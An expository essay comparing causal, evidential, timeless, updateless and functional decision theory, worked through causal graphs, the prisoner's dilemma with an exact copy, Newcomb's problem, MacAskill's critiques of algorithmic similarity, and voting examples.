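# Timeless, Functional and Updateless Decision Theory: What Each Lets an Agent Treat as Under Its Control

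## What it means to intervene on an act, an algorithm or a policy

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Since the late 1970s, philosophers have argued mostly over two answers, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are newer rivals to both. They were developed from 2009 onwards on the forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. Their main authors are Wei Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

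Under all five theories, an agent compares her options in the same general way. She supposes that she takes each option in turn, works out what would probably happen, and picks the one with the best prospects. The theories differ over what else she should suppose is different. Take a woman who will in fact stay at home tonight and asks what would happen if she went out. Causal decision theorists suppose that only her movements and their effects are different. Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that her whole line of reasoning came out differently, and with it the forecast of a friend who knows exactly how she reasons.

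### Causal graphs and the do-operator

To state exactly what differs in an imagined world, decision theorists borrow a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from each variable to those it directly determines. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains it with a five-variable model of a slippery pavement, which works just as well with three:

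Rain → Wet → Slippery

The graph needs numbers, and these are only for illustration. Rain falls on 30% of days. The pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and on 10% of dry ones, when somebody has run a sprinkler. A wet pavement is slippery 80% of the time and a dry one 5% of the time. Because slipperiness depends on rain only through wetness, the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product of three factors (the upright bar means "given"):

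P(rain, wet, slippery) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) × P(slippery | wet)

A person who sees a wet pavement has reason to think that it rained. The pavement is wet on 34% of days (27% with rain and 7% without), so seeing it wet raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. A person who empties a bucket of water onto the pavement has no such reason, although the pavement is just as wet.

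Pearl's do-operator represents interventions such as the bucket. To apply do(Wet = wet), the modeller sets Wet to wet, cuts every arrow into it and recomputes whatever lies downstream. This removes the arrow from Rain to Wet, along with the factor P(wet | rain), but keeps the arrow from Wet to Slippery.

| | Before | After seeing a wet pavement | After do(Wet = wet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
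| Probability of a wet pavement | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a slippery pavement | 0.305 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Yudkowsky also describes the graph as a list of assignments that a computer runs in order. One line computes Rain, the next computes Wet from Rain, and the last computes Slippery from Wet. To intervene, we replace the middle line with "Wet ← wet" and run the program again.

Cutting the arrows into a variable means treating it as unrelated to everything except its effects, so the choice of variable matters a great deal. Decision theorists who fully accept Pearl's framework can still disagree about where in the graph an agent's choice belongs.

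### Two ways to fill in "if I did a"

All these theories are theories of expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome would be if she took the option. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, adapt a formula from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper that keeps the "if" as an open slot:

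EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, x is what the agent has observed, and U(o) is the utility of o. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would happen if the agent did a after observing x. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1999 that an agent whose preferences and conditional beliefs satisfy certain axioms will maximise a quantity of this form, but his theorem doesn't specify how to calculate that probability. The theories can therefore agree on the utility of every outcome and still disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky describes the disagreement between CDT and EDT as "purely over probability assignments".

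An agent who follows EDT fills the slot by conditioning on the act, as if she had just heard the news that she had done it:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

An agent who follows CDT fills it by intervening on the act:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o)

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between picking up a $1 bill and picking up a $100 bill. An agent who takes the $1 bill probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. To add numbers, suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the stranger is there, and that her hand responds to cues she has not consciously noticed, so that she takes the $1 bill in 99% of cases when he is there and in 1% of cases when he is not. The graph again has three variables, with arrows from Stranger to Act, from Stranger to Payoff and from Act to Payoff.

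If she conditions on taking the $1, the probability of the stranger rises to one half, because 0.01 × 0.99 equals 0.99 × 0.01. The $1 bill is then worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1 = $500.50 to her, compared with $100 for the other bill. If she intervenes, she starts from the same beliefs but cuts the arrow from Stranger to Act, so the probability stays at 1% and the $1 bill is worth 0.01 × $1,000 + 0.99 × $1 = $10.99.

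Many evidentialists would object to this set-up. An agent who can feel which act she is inclined towards may condition on that feeling first, and the act then gives her no further evidence about the stranger. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. It shows that EDT's answer depends on how much the agent knows about her own inclinations, whereas CDT's answer here does not.

The two formulas also require different kinds of knowledge. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that an evidentialist can estimate her probabilities by observing what similar agents choose and how they fare. A causal decision theorist needs something closer to a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts and nobody else in the situation could have foreseen the assignment. If everything correlated with an act is an effect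 of that act, the two estimates are the same, and so are the recommendations.

Both formulas condition on the observation x. An agent who follows EDT or CDT therefore updates on what she has seen before she rates her options, and in that sense both theories are updateful. An updateless agent instead rates her options by her prior, the probabilities she held before the observation.

### Why an algorithm's output is a logical fact

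TDT, UDT and FDT apply the supposition to the agent's decision algorithm instead of her act. The algorithm is the computation that takes her observations and returns her choice. If it is deterministic, its output on a given input is logically necessary, just as the sum of 6288 and 1048 is. A damaged calculator might display another number, but the sum is 7336 in every possible world. Likewise, if a deterministic function returns "take the umbrella" on a certain input, it returns that on the same input in every possible world.

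An act can differ from the one the agent's reasoning selected without breaking any law of logic. A woman whose reasoning ends in "take the umbrella" might stumble and leave without it. This makes it fairly easy to understand the supposition behind CDT, that something from outside makes the body do something else. But if a function in fact returns "take it" on a given input, the supposition that this very function returned "leave it" on that input describes no possible situation. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles; in the literature on TDT and UDT the usual name is logical counterfactuals. The standard way to assess an ordinary "what if" is to look at the most similar possible world where the supposition holds, and here there is no such world. Classical logic doesn't help either, because anything follows from a contradiction.

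An agent who compares the possible outputs of her algorithm has to suppose each of them in turn, though all but one are impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this and replies that the agent has not finished deciding, so she does not know which of the worlds she imagines are inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares add that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison makes the practice look less strange but does not supply rules for it, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

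Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), a philosopher and critic of FDT, asks why the supposition has to be impossible, when the agent could simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. That supposition is contingent, since agents who choose A are possible even if none follows FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she decided by some other function. They objected that a predictor who has modelled her actual function would have to treat that function as though it behaved like the other one, so the agent would still be supposing something impossible.

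The reply is weaker against Schwarz than it may seem. When a predictor bases a forecast on examining the agent, a different kind of agent would have led to a different forecast, and supposing this involves no breach of logic. A distant system that runs the same algorithm but has never had contact with her is a harder case. Supposing that she is a different kind of agent leaves open what kind of agent the distant system is, whereas supposing that the shared algorithm has a different output settles both. Anna Salamon made a related distinction in the 2009 post *Decision theory*. An agent may intervene on her physical "innards", the circuitry that links what she senses to what she does, and so change only what they physically cause, or she may intervene on the output of the algorithm they carry out.

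### Act, output and policy

Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished types from tokens. The word "banana", for example, contains three tokens of one type, the letter "a". Yudkowsky and Soares apply this distinction to choice by saying that a CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action is a", while an FDT agent intervenes on the type. The token is one bodily event at one time and place. The type is what the decision function returns, and changing it changes every instance, meaning every physical place where the algorithm runs or where somebody accurately predicts it.

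How much of the function to change is a separate matter. Suppose an agent hears one of two weather forecasts each morning, "wet" or "dry", and then either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. A policy is a complete mapping from every possible observation to an action. With two observations and two actions there are four:

| Policy | On hearing "wet" | On hearing "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Always take | take | take |
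| Follow the forecast | take | leave |
| Defy the forecast | leave | take |
| Never take | leave | leave |

On Tuesday the forecast is "wet". The act is a particular hand moving towards a particular umbrella at eight o'clock, and the table does not include it. The policy is a whole row of the table, and the output on the input "wet" is a single cell.

An agent who sets the output on "wet" to "take" narrows the table to its first two rows. She has to rely on her beliefs about herself to predict her output on "dry". If she is 70% confident that she would leave the umbrella on hearing "dry", and she learns nothing about one cell by setting the other, she gives "Follow the forecast" a weight of 0.7 and "Always take" a weight of 0.3. An agent who sets the policy fixes both cells together, so she doesn't have to predict either. But she has more options to choose from, since even three actions and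 ten possible observations give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies. Setting the whole policy rather than one output can only matter if what happens after one forecast depends on what she would have done after the other.

Policies, too, can be tokens or types. MacDermott and colleagues imagine two agents whose policies are compiled from identical source code. Intervening on the compiled policy inside one machine changes only that machine, while intervening on how the code compiles everywhere changes both. They call the first a physical notion of causality and the second a logical one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) likewise lists policy selection and logical counterfactuals as separate insights, and an agent could adopt either without the other.

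### Who proposed what, and when

Dai published updateless decision theory in the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, before Yudkowsky had published TDT. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S that has received an input X, and to consider what would follow if S returned Y on that input instead of Z. The agent therefore chooses one output for one input, and it rates the candidates without first conditioning on X. This version is now known as UDT1. In February 2010 Dai proposed a revision, UDT1.1, in which the agent chooses a whole policy. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes how the agent works out the best mapping from inputs to outputs before using any input, then returns that mapping's output for the input it receives. The term "intervention" fits UDT only loosely, because Dai's post contains no causal graph. Pearl would cut arrows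 in such a graph, whereas Dai's agent uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for whatever forms beliefs about the consequences of each output.

Yudkowsky sketched TDT on 19 August 2009 in the post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, partly to answer a question from Dai. The full paper followed in 2010, after UDT1 had been posted on the forum. A TDT agent first updates on her observations, as CDT and EDT agents do. She then intervenes on the output of the abstract computation she is running as she decides. Yudkowsky gives this computation its own node in the causal graph.

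Yudkowsky and Soares set out FDT in their 2017 paper. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function. She uses her observation to identify which output she is setting, but does not condition on that observation. Yudkowsky and Soares name Dai's post and Yudkowsky's earlier paper among several forerunners, and claim as their own contribution a single simple rule that needs no adjustment between problems. The rule is to choose as if setting what the function returns, which is the core that TDT and UDT share. Their equations range over actions, but in a footnote they give the form they prefer, which ranges over policies, and say that the difference affects none of the cases in the paper.

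## Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy: one computation in two places

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein consider a single round between two identical deterministic agents who know they are identical and cannot communicate or agree on anything beforehand. Each cell of the table lists the agent's utility first and her copy's second.

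| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Identical deterministic agents in identical situations do the same thing. Unless one of them malfunctions, the game can only end at (2, 2) or (1, 1). The agent knows this before she chooses, but the theories disagree about how she should use this knowledge.

### Intervening on one player

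The causal graph is small. An arrow runs from the agent's act to her payoff and another from the copy's act to her payoff, and no arrow joins the two acts. When a CDT agent supposes that she cooperates, she sets her own act and leaves the copy's act alone. Let p be her probability that the copy cooperates. Her two options are then worth:

Cooperate: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

Defect: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

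Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p. The copy does the same sums, so both defect and each gets 1.

A CDT agent can know that her opponent is a copy. After following the argument through, she can conclude that the copy will defect too, lower p to nearly 0 and correctly expect a payoff of 1. But when she works out what she would have got by cooperating, she still holds the copy's defection fixed, so her answer is 0. She is therefore comparing her actual payoff with the payoff from an outcome in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which two working copies cannot produce.

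Many philosophers, including David Lewis and James Joyce, accept this comparison and hold that defecting is rational. Soares and Fallenstein agree only for a programmer who can alter one of the agents after the copying but before the game. She should make it defect, as CDT advises. If she is instead writing the single program that both agents will run, they think she should make it cooperate. An agent who is deciding has to work out which of these positions is more like her own. CDT treats her as if she were altering one agent, while TDT treats her as if she were writing the program for both.

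### Why the common physical cause is not enough

Yudkowsky argues that an ordinary causal graph cannot link the two players' acts, even though the players have a common origin. His example is a pair of calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987 and display the result at the same moment. An observer has inspected both transistor by transistor and found them in working order. She has not done the multiplication, but she knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of 50%.

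She gives a 50% probability to both displays showing 669,186, because she is sure that they will agree. If they were independent, she would give it 25%. Yudkowsky illustrates this with bets. She might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian display shows 669,186, and another $1 for one that wins $10 if the display on Neptune shows 669,168, but she wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen.

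Causal graphs obey the Markov condition. It implies that if neither of two events affects the other, an observer who knows all their common causes learns nothing more about one by observing the other, provided she has not also seen any joint effect of the two. Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* illustrates this with two copies of a letter, sealed in envelopes and sent to Mars and Venus. Someone who has not read the letter learns what is in one envelope by opening the other, but someone who read it before it was copied learns nothing by opening either.

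The calculators don't fit this pattern. The factory that made them is a common cause, but the observer has already inspected everything about them that the factory could have influenced. She could still use the display on Neptune to predict the one in Mongolia. A graph containing only the physical causes would therefore give her the wrong probabilities.

Yudkowsky adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. Nobody observes this latent node directly, so the observer has to infer its value from something it affects, such as a third calculator in her hand. Once she has done so, the two displays are independent again, apart from accidents such as stray radiation. The node represents her uncertainty about what follows from facts she already has, and this uncertainty obeys the same rules as uncertainty about a physical cause. An observer who instantly knew every logical consequence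 of her beliefs would not need the node. Yudkowsky does not claim that a number exists somewhere and acts on the screens.

The node represents a computation in the narrow sense of an algorithm with all its inputs filled in. For example, 678 × 987 is a computation with only one result, whereas the algorithm "multiply by 987" can return many, depending on the input.

### Building the graph for the dilemma

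Yudkowsky draws such graphs for the calculators and for Newcomb's problem. The same construction works for the exact copy:

1. Draw the physical causes. The copying process produces both players' starting states, each state leads to an act, and the two acts determine the payoffs.
2. Add a node D for the output of the computation that both players are running. Its value is "cooperate" or "defect", and neither player has worked it out yet.
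3. Draw an arrow from D to each instance, here the agent's act and the copy's act.
4. Condition on the known starting state, which includes the players' program, their preferences and the rules of the game.
5. Cut any arrows into D and set it to one of its values.
6. Recompute everything downstream of D, then go back and do the same for the other value.

The part of the graph that matters for the choice is:

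Agent's act ← D → Copy's act

Setting D to "cooperate" makes both acts "cooperate" and gives the agent 2, while setting it to "defect" makes both "defect" and gives her 1. So she cooperates, and so does her copy. No signal passes between them, and neither needs to care about the other's payoff.

The formula in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, put in the notation used above for CDT and EDT, is:

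TDT: EU(a) = Σ P(this computation yields a ↪ o | rest of universe) × U(o)

The agent returns whichever value of a gives the highest total. In this dilemma she sees nothing after the game begins, so she doesn't have to decide how observations that depend on her choice fit into "rest of universe". The words "this computation" refer to the calculation that contains the formula. This self-reference isn't viciously circular, because a program can contain a description of itself and a variable for its own output before that output has been computed.

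Without the cut in step 5, an agent who has worked out that cooperating is worth 2 could misjudge defecting. She might reason that she always chooses the best option, so if she defects, defecting must be worth at least 2. This follows from what she has supposed and what she knows about herself, but it is useless as an estimate of what defecting would bring. After the cut, she can't infer anything from the supposed output about the reasoning that would have led to it, so she evaluates defection only by its results and finds that it is worth 1.

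Step 4 matters when something in the agent's background affects both her choice and her prospects. In an example of Yudkowsky's, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. But most chewers carry the gene, so chewers die far more often overall than non-chewers, and an agent who simply conditions on her act will avoid gum. A TDT agent conditions on whatever she knows about her starting state and then varies D. The gene may have influenced which computation she runs, but it is neither an instance nor a prediction of that computation, so there is no arrow from D to the gene. Her probability of having the gene is therefore the same whichever output she supposes, so she chews gum.

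### Whether the arrows assume the answer

Anybody who wants accurate probabilities needs the extra node, whatever she thinks about rational choice. For example, a spectator who has examined both players and then sees one of them cooperate will bet that the other does too. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* uses the calculators to show why the node is needed, in answer to the objection that the copy follows D only because TDT's defenders drew an arrow from one to the other.

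This justifies including the node but does not settle where the agent should intervene. Yudkowsky himself says that a person can use these graphs without following TDT. A causal decision theorist could accept D and both its arrows and still intervene on her own act rather than on D. The probabilities of D and of the copy's act would then stay the same, so defecting would again come out ahead by 1.

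Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate reason for cutting at D. His main one is that an agent who imagines the same computation returning "cooperate" in one place and "defect" in the other can see that this is impossible. If she instead imagines a different value for D, that may also be impossible, but she can't tell which value is the impossible one until she has finished deciding.

The causal theorist can reply, as Yudkowsky fairly acknowledges, that she is imagining an outside force pressing the other button. Her act would then differ from the output of her computation while the copy's act still matched it, without contradiction. So the charge of inconsistency only works against someone who imagines her own reasoning ending differently while the copy's identical reasoning stays the same. For everyone else, the dispute is about which supposition is relevant to a choice. An agent wondering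 what to do usually wants to know what would happen if she decided differently, rather than if her hand slipped. That favours Yudkowsky, but it is a judgement about deliberation that the calculator example doesn't prove.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent already has its graph, just as a CDT agent already has a causal graph. Pearl has methods for inferring causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent for the arrows that leave a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. It matters little with an exact copy, because the problem description specifies where the computation runs.

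### Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has since gone away.

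Lewis showed in 1979 that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares make the match clear with their choice of payoffs. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The copy's cooperation then corresponds to a full box, and the agent's defection to taking the extra $1,000.

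A CDT agent intervenes on her act, which leaves the contents of box B as they were. If q is her probability that the box is full, she calculates:

One box: q × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

She takes both boxes whatever q is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she will nearly always find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

To show how a predictor could be so good, Yudkowsky describes a man called Andy whose mind runs on a computer. The experimenters copy him at seven o'clock, run the copy in the same surroundings, play it the same recording about the boxes, and fill box B or leave it empty according to what the copy chooses. The original Andy then makes his choice at eight. The two Andys are related in the same way as the two calculators. Inspecting the seven o'clock Andy does not remove the correlation between them, so the graph needs a node for the output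 of Andy's computation, with arrows to both Andys.

For a predictor who is sometimes wrong, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, because graphs of this type are poorly suited to representing uncertainty about mathematics. With an accuracy of 99%, setting D gives:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

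Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A TDT agent takes one box. At these prizes she would do so for any predictor whose accuracy, on the same assumptions, exceeds 50.05%.

Once she has worked this out, she is about 99% sure that box B is full, and she may be tempted to take box A as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she has to evaluate that option by the same method. She can take both boxes only if her computation returns "both", and in that case the predictor has probably left box B empty. Her confidence that box B is full depends on her taking only that box.

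The agent doesn't believe that her choice sends anything back in time. Yudkowsky suggests that decision theorists say a decision "determines" outcomes rather than "changes" them. The contents of the box are fixed, and her decision is too if she is deterministic, but the contents can still depend on the decision.

Causal theorists usually appeal to dominance to defend taking both boxes. Whether box B is full or empty, both boxes together contain $1,000 more than box B alone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every theory has its own notion of dominance, which depends on what the agent holds fixed. Taking both boxes dominates if she holds the prediction fixed, but taking one box is better if she instead holds fixed that the prediction nearly always matches her choice. Dominance is therefore not a neutral argument for CDT, but this reply gives no independent support to FDT either.

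Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on how much money each kind of agent can expect to win. The standard reply is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that nobody should revise a theory of rationality to please her, since a predictor could just as well reward people who always choose the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the alphabetical predictor would be rewarding a method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives the million to any agent who will take one box, however the agent reaches that decision.

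A CDT agent would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction. Causal theorists can accept this, since binding herself at that point would cause the predictor to fill the box. But they deny that a good reason to bind oneself before the prediction is a reason to act afterwards as if one had done so. The larger winnings show that it pays to be a predictable one-boxer, but they don't settle whether taking one box is rational once the box is closed.

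Yudkowsky also objects to the beliefs a CDT agent uses while she deliberates. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and she takes 63% as her probability that it is full now. A third button lets her take both boxes and bet $100 that box B is full, for a payout of $500. The bet looks worth $215 to her, because 0.63 × $500 is $315. But a predictor who foresees that she will press a two-box button leaves the box empty, and she loses her stake. She can avoid this loss by predicting her own choice first and lowering her 63% accordingly, though she still takes both boxes. The example therefore counts only against a version of CDT in which the agent ignores what her own intentions tell her about the box.

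### FDT and UDT1 give the same answers

An FDT agent also intervenes on an output. If F(x) stands for what her decision function returns on observation x, given her beliefs and her graph, the equation of Yudkowsky and Soares amounts to:

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

In the dilemma and in Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing that could tell one possible course of events from another, so F(x) has arrows to the same nodes as D and plays the same role. For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that their FDT agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing. In the dilemma, the equation gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

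In Dai's UDT1, the agent asks what would follow if her algorithm S returned "cooperate" on the input X, which here is a description of the game. Her copy also runs S on X, so it would return "cooperate" too. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes the UDT agent as counting every instance of her computation that has received exactly the same inputs. UDT1 rates the options without first conditioning on X, but this makes no difference here because possible worlds in which S never receives X add the same amount to both options' ratings.

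In the table, p and q are the CDT agent's probabilities that the copy cooperates and that box B is full.

| | Cooperate | Defect | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2p | 2p + 1 | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| EDT | 2 | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| TDT | 2 | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | 2 | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| UDT1 | 2 | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The figures for EDT assume that the agent gives each act a nonzero probability and that the tickle defence does not apply. Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for one-boxing under EDT, which is inconsistent with their 99% accuracy for the predictor. An EDT agent calculates these figures by treating her act as evidence, and the gum example shows that this can lead her to choose differently from a TDT agent.

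Both problems separate TDT, FDT and UDT1 from CDT, but not from one another. Every instance of the computation receives the same input, so choosing one output settles what they all do. The agent also sees nothing that would have been different if she had chosen differently, so it doesn't matter whether she updates on what she sees before choosing.

### Supposing a different function instead

In the variant mentioned earlier, which Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT′, the agent supposes that she decides by some function other than her real one, d. She goes through a list of functions that excludes d, asks how she would fare if she ran each of them, and imitates the best. This appears to avoid logical counterfactuals.

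Suppose the list consists of f₁, which always takes one box, and f₂, which always takes both. An agent can run f₁ without contradiction, but the predictor studied d. If the agent imagines running f₁ herself but holds the forecast of d fixed, box B is still full with probability q. Running f₁ is then worth q × $1,000,000 and running f₂ is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

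To get $990,000 for f₁, she has to imagine that the predictor's forecast matches f₁. But the predictor was forecasting d, so she is again supposing that d returned something it may not return.

She has the same difficulty in the dilemma because her copy also runs d, and replacing d in one player doesn't change the other. If the copy was made from her, she can suppose that she was already running f₁ when she was copied. But to do so she must ignore what she knows about the starting state in this problem, which is that it contains d. Supposing an earlier replacement also doesn't help if the players have no common origin. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of this, in which members of two species develop the same decision theory independently.

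## Near copies: which systems change with the decision

The exact copy was an easy case because we knew where the computation was running. Most people who face similar choices are not exact copies. A voter reasons a little like some other voters, and a predictor may have only a rough idea of how the agent thinks. Before an agent can suppose that her algorithm returned a different output, she needs a rule for which other systems would then behave differently.

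### Subjunctive dependence

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example is two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. When an FDT agent considers a decision, she supposes changes in everything that subjunctively depends on her decision function's output, and in nothing else.

Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. If it had displayed something else, she would have written something else, so her note also depends on the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. The scribe's calculator is pink, and so is another in Tokyo. If she had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink, so the two colours are only correlated.

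Predictors are a less clear case because a predictor need not run the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares include her because she has an accurate model of that function, and they think that errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it. Including her goes beyond their definition, which covers only systems that compute the same function. They don't specify how crude the model can be before her forecast merely correlates with the choice.

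### Which function does a calculator compute?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no fact of the matter about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so for 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the answer, which is a different algorithm. But if people in that country mark positive numbers with a minus sign and leave negative ones bare, the two calculators run the same algorithm. Inspecting the circuits would not show which description is right.

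MacAskill thinks the same holds for a predictor who simulates the agent. Whether she has run the agent's algorithm depends on how the simulation's symbols are interpreted. FDT recommends taking one box if she has and both if she hasn't.

A defender of FDT has a good reply, at least for the foreign calculator. The agent needs the outputs to correspond reliably, but they can be in different notations. Anyone who knows how the two machines work will expect −7336 on one when she sees 7336 on the other, whatever she thinks the minus sign means. She can draw one node for the sum, with an arrow to each display, and let one of the arrows reverse the sign. Likewise, a simulation that answers in French is as useful to a predictor as one that answers in English.

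In a harder example from MacAskill, some process in the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision algorithm. This is possible because, on most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if we can map its states onto the algorithm's states, and many such mappings exist. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with her choice, but that is clearly irrelevant to whether she should take one box. A defender of FDT could allow only mappings that would help somebody predict one system from the other in advance, which would rule out any that can be constructed only after seeing how both processes turned out. This restriction is sensible, but nobody has yet developed it into an account of computation that gives FDT the answers its defenders want.

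Other defenders place the link in the agent's model, agreeing that it is not a fact about the world. One of them commented on the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The commenter thinks one person's decision is linked to another's by how the first models the second. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this view. They compare the scenarios an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, and they take no position on whether computations exist as objects in their own right.

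Even if MacAskill's two interpretations are just two ways of drawing a graph, the agent can't choose between them only by how well they predict. In the gum example, a model that includes the gene predicts deaths better than one that leaves it out, yet a TDT agent must not let the gene vary with her choice. She needs some other reason to draw an arrow from her computation to the predictor but not to the gene. Without one, two agents with the same evidence could draw different graphs and get opposite advice from FDT, and neither would have made a mistake.

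### From a correlation to a prediction

A predictor can also be reliable without modelling the agent's reasoning. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, because supposing that the agent's decision procedure gives a different output does not change her nationality. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably disagree, because their argument was always about a prediction that depends on the agent's decision.

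In MacAskill's next example, a physical condition, like the gum gene, makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money is instead put there by a person who examines the agent and finds the condition. She is predicting the agent's choice, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. We can imagine cases in between, where the examiner understands less and less of what she is doing. At some point a tiny difference in the examiner must reverse FDT's advice, which MacAskill finds implausible.

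A reversal can be harmless. Every theory that compares expected utilities has thresholds, and the TDT agent in Newcomb's problem switches to two boxes when the predictor's accuracy falls below 50.05%, but near that threshold her two options are worth almost the same. But if a system either computes her function or doesn't, the value of one-boxing could drop by hundreds of thousands of dollars at once. To avoid this, FDT needs dependence to come in degrees. Levinstein and Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that a full specification of FDT will require a theory of "algorithmic similarity" as well as one of logical counterfactuals.

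### How many votes one decision moves

The effect of a vote depends on which other votes are taken to change with it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which covers TDT, FDT and their relatives, describes an election in which Kang beats Kodos by 8,001 votes to 8,000. A CDT agent who voted for Kang holds all the other votes fixed. Kodos would have won if she had switched, so she concludes that she swung the election, as did each of the other 8,000 Kang voters. By the same reasoning, no single vote would have made a difference if Kang had won by 8,003 to 8,000.

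Arbital treats this as an odd result. A causal theorist can reply that it is odd only if we confuse what one vote changes with how much credit each voter deserves. The calculation is very different for an agent who supposes that like-minded voters' choices change with hers. Arbital describes 900 others who decide whether to vote much as she does. If all 901 vote for Kang in the second election, she calculates that if they had all stayed at home, his total would have been 7,102 and he would have lost by 898.

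The Arbital page *rationality of voting in elections* has a larger example, in which Kodos beats Kang by 50,833 votes to 50,220. A Kang supporter who stayed at home would have needed 613 others to vote with her to change the winner. The page advises weighing what the whole group's votes would achieve against the time all its members would spend, which is about two hours each for reading about the candidates and getting to the polling station. Strictly, FDT's formula includes the others' time only if the agent cares about it.

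No two voters run exactly the same algorithm, so the number of people whose choices change with a given voter's is an open question. It may even differ between parts of her decision. Many people may decide whether to vote in roughly the way she does, while far fewer choose between the candidates as she does.

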